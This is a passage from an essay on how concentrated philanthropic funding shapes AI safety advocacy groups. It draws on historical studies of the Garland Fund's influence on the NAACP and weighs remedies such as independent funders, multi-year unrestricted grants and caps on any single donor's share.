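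He replies that money matters most at the start. A group needs enough to develop a message and win over a few politicians, but after that, extra money mostly goes into elections like the New York primary that Bores lost. The next million would do more good if it were spent starting a new group that can talk to people existing groups can't reach, such as a Republican who distrusts anyone with ties to Democratic donors.

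This seems right about money but less so about people. Leicht calls the shortage of talent a serious bottleneck and says a new group needs experienced operatives and time to earn trust. If there are only 20 such people in Washington, dividing them among ten groups could leave every group too weak to matter. For the next year or two, donors may have to choose between a few strong organisations and a wide range of weak ones.

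### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Donors have had this kind of power over earlier movements too. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis studied the NAACP, the leading American civil-rights organisation, and the Garland Fund, which the heir Charles Garland set up in 1922 to support radical causes. In the early 1920s the NAACP put much of its effort into fighting lynching and mob violence. Francis argues that the fund used its money to move the NAACP towards education, and she calls this "movement capture".

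Philanthropy helped pay for the legal campaign against segregated schools, which eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision that declared them unconstitutional. The victory is among the most celebrated that donors have supported, but it is uncomfortable for them because, according to Francis, a funder can back a worthy campaign that succeeds and still displace the work that the people concerned thought most urgent.

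Not all evidence points to capture. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP for most of the 1920s, sat on the fund's board, so the organisation had a voice in the fund's decisions. The fund paid only part of what it promised, because the stock market crash reduced its assets. The NAACP also kept lobbying for a federal anti-lynching law throughout the 1930s.

The sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied the civil-rights movement as a whole in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986). They found that foundations mostly reacted to protest rather than starting it, and that their money favoured moderate groups with professional staff. They called this channelling. The money strengthened the parts of the movement that litigated and lobbied more than the parts that organised ordinary people, though it did not simply buy off the movement's leaders.

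The civil-rights movement had members and protests before most of the foundation money arrived, but donors funded many AI safety groups from the start, so there was no mass movement to divert. Francis was also describing white donors with power over a Black organisation, whereas AI safety funders and their grantees often come from the same circles and already agree. Funders therefore seldom need to pressure grantees, and people with different priorities may never have had a group for funders to capture.

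Channelling is a more realistic danger for people who live near data centres. They organised without philanthropists and mostly care about things like noise and electricity bills, but safety donors could find them useful allies. If local groups accept that money and soon spend their meetings on tests for advanced models, they will be following Jenkins and Eckert's pattern. To detect such a shift, researchers could record what these groups campaign for now, before any large grants arrive.

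### More donors, longer grants and caps

Having more funders, the most popular remedy, helps only if they decide independently. Suppose an unusual but good proposal has a 20 per cent chance of persuading any one funder. If five funders decide independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 67 per cent, but if all five follow the same adviser, it is still 20 per cent.

Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, so there are fewer independent judgements than donors. But it says it welcomes rivals. It admits it was slow to see that technical safety research had become more valuable, and it was glad that the separate AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some. New money from AI company employees could add many more donors, though a large share of them will have the same employer.

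Unrestricted grants that last several years would let groups choose their own priorities. If the Garland Fund had given the NAACP the same money with no purpose attached, it could have spent the money on fighting lynching or on schools. Longer grants also suit lobbying, because a group may need years to earn the trust of congressional staff, and CAIP lasted only two. But a three-year grant would also have protected CAIP from the consequences of its hiring mistakes.

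Even an unrestricted grant runs out, so a group that wants it renewed may avoid offending the funder in the final year. Funders could make it less risky to disagree with them by promising a final grant, enough for a year, to any group they stop funding. Open Philanthropy gave the Foundation for American Innovation a final grant when it stopped funding the group.

A cap on any one donor's share of a group's income deals with dependence more directly. If a group takes no more than half its income from Good Ventures, every dollar from someone else lets it accept a dollar from Good Ventures, and Coefficient Giving has sometimes offered formal matching grants on those terms. With a cap of a quarter, the group would have to raise $3 elsewhere for each $1 from Good Ventures. The group would then be much safer if Good Ventures left, but other donors would have more power over how fast it could grow.

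Strict caps on funding from a single donor would be hardest on new and unpopular groups, which may have only one willing patron. Most of the citizen groups in Walker's survey needed outside money to get started, so a sensible cap would apply only after the first few years. It would also have to count everything a person gives, including money given through different funds. Horizon's two largest listed grants in 2024 came through different donor-advised funds, and the tax filings can't show whether the same person funded both.
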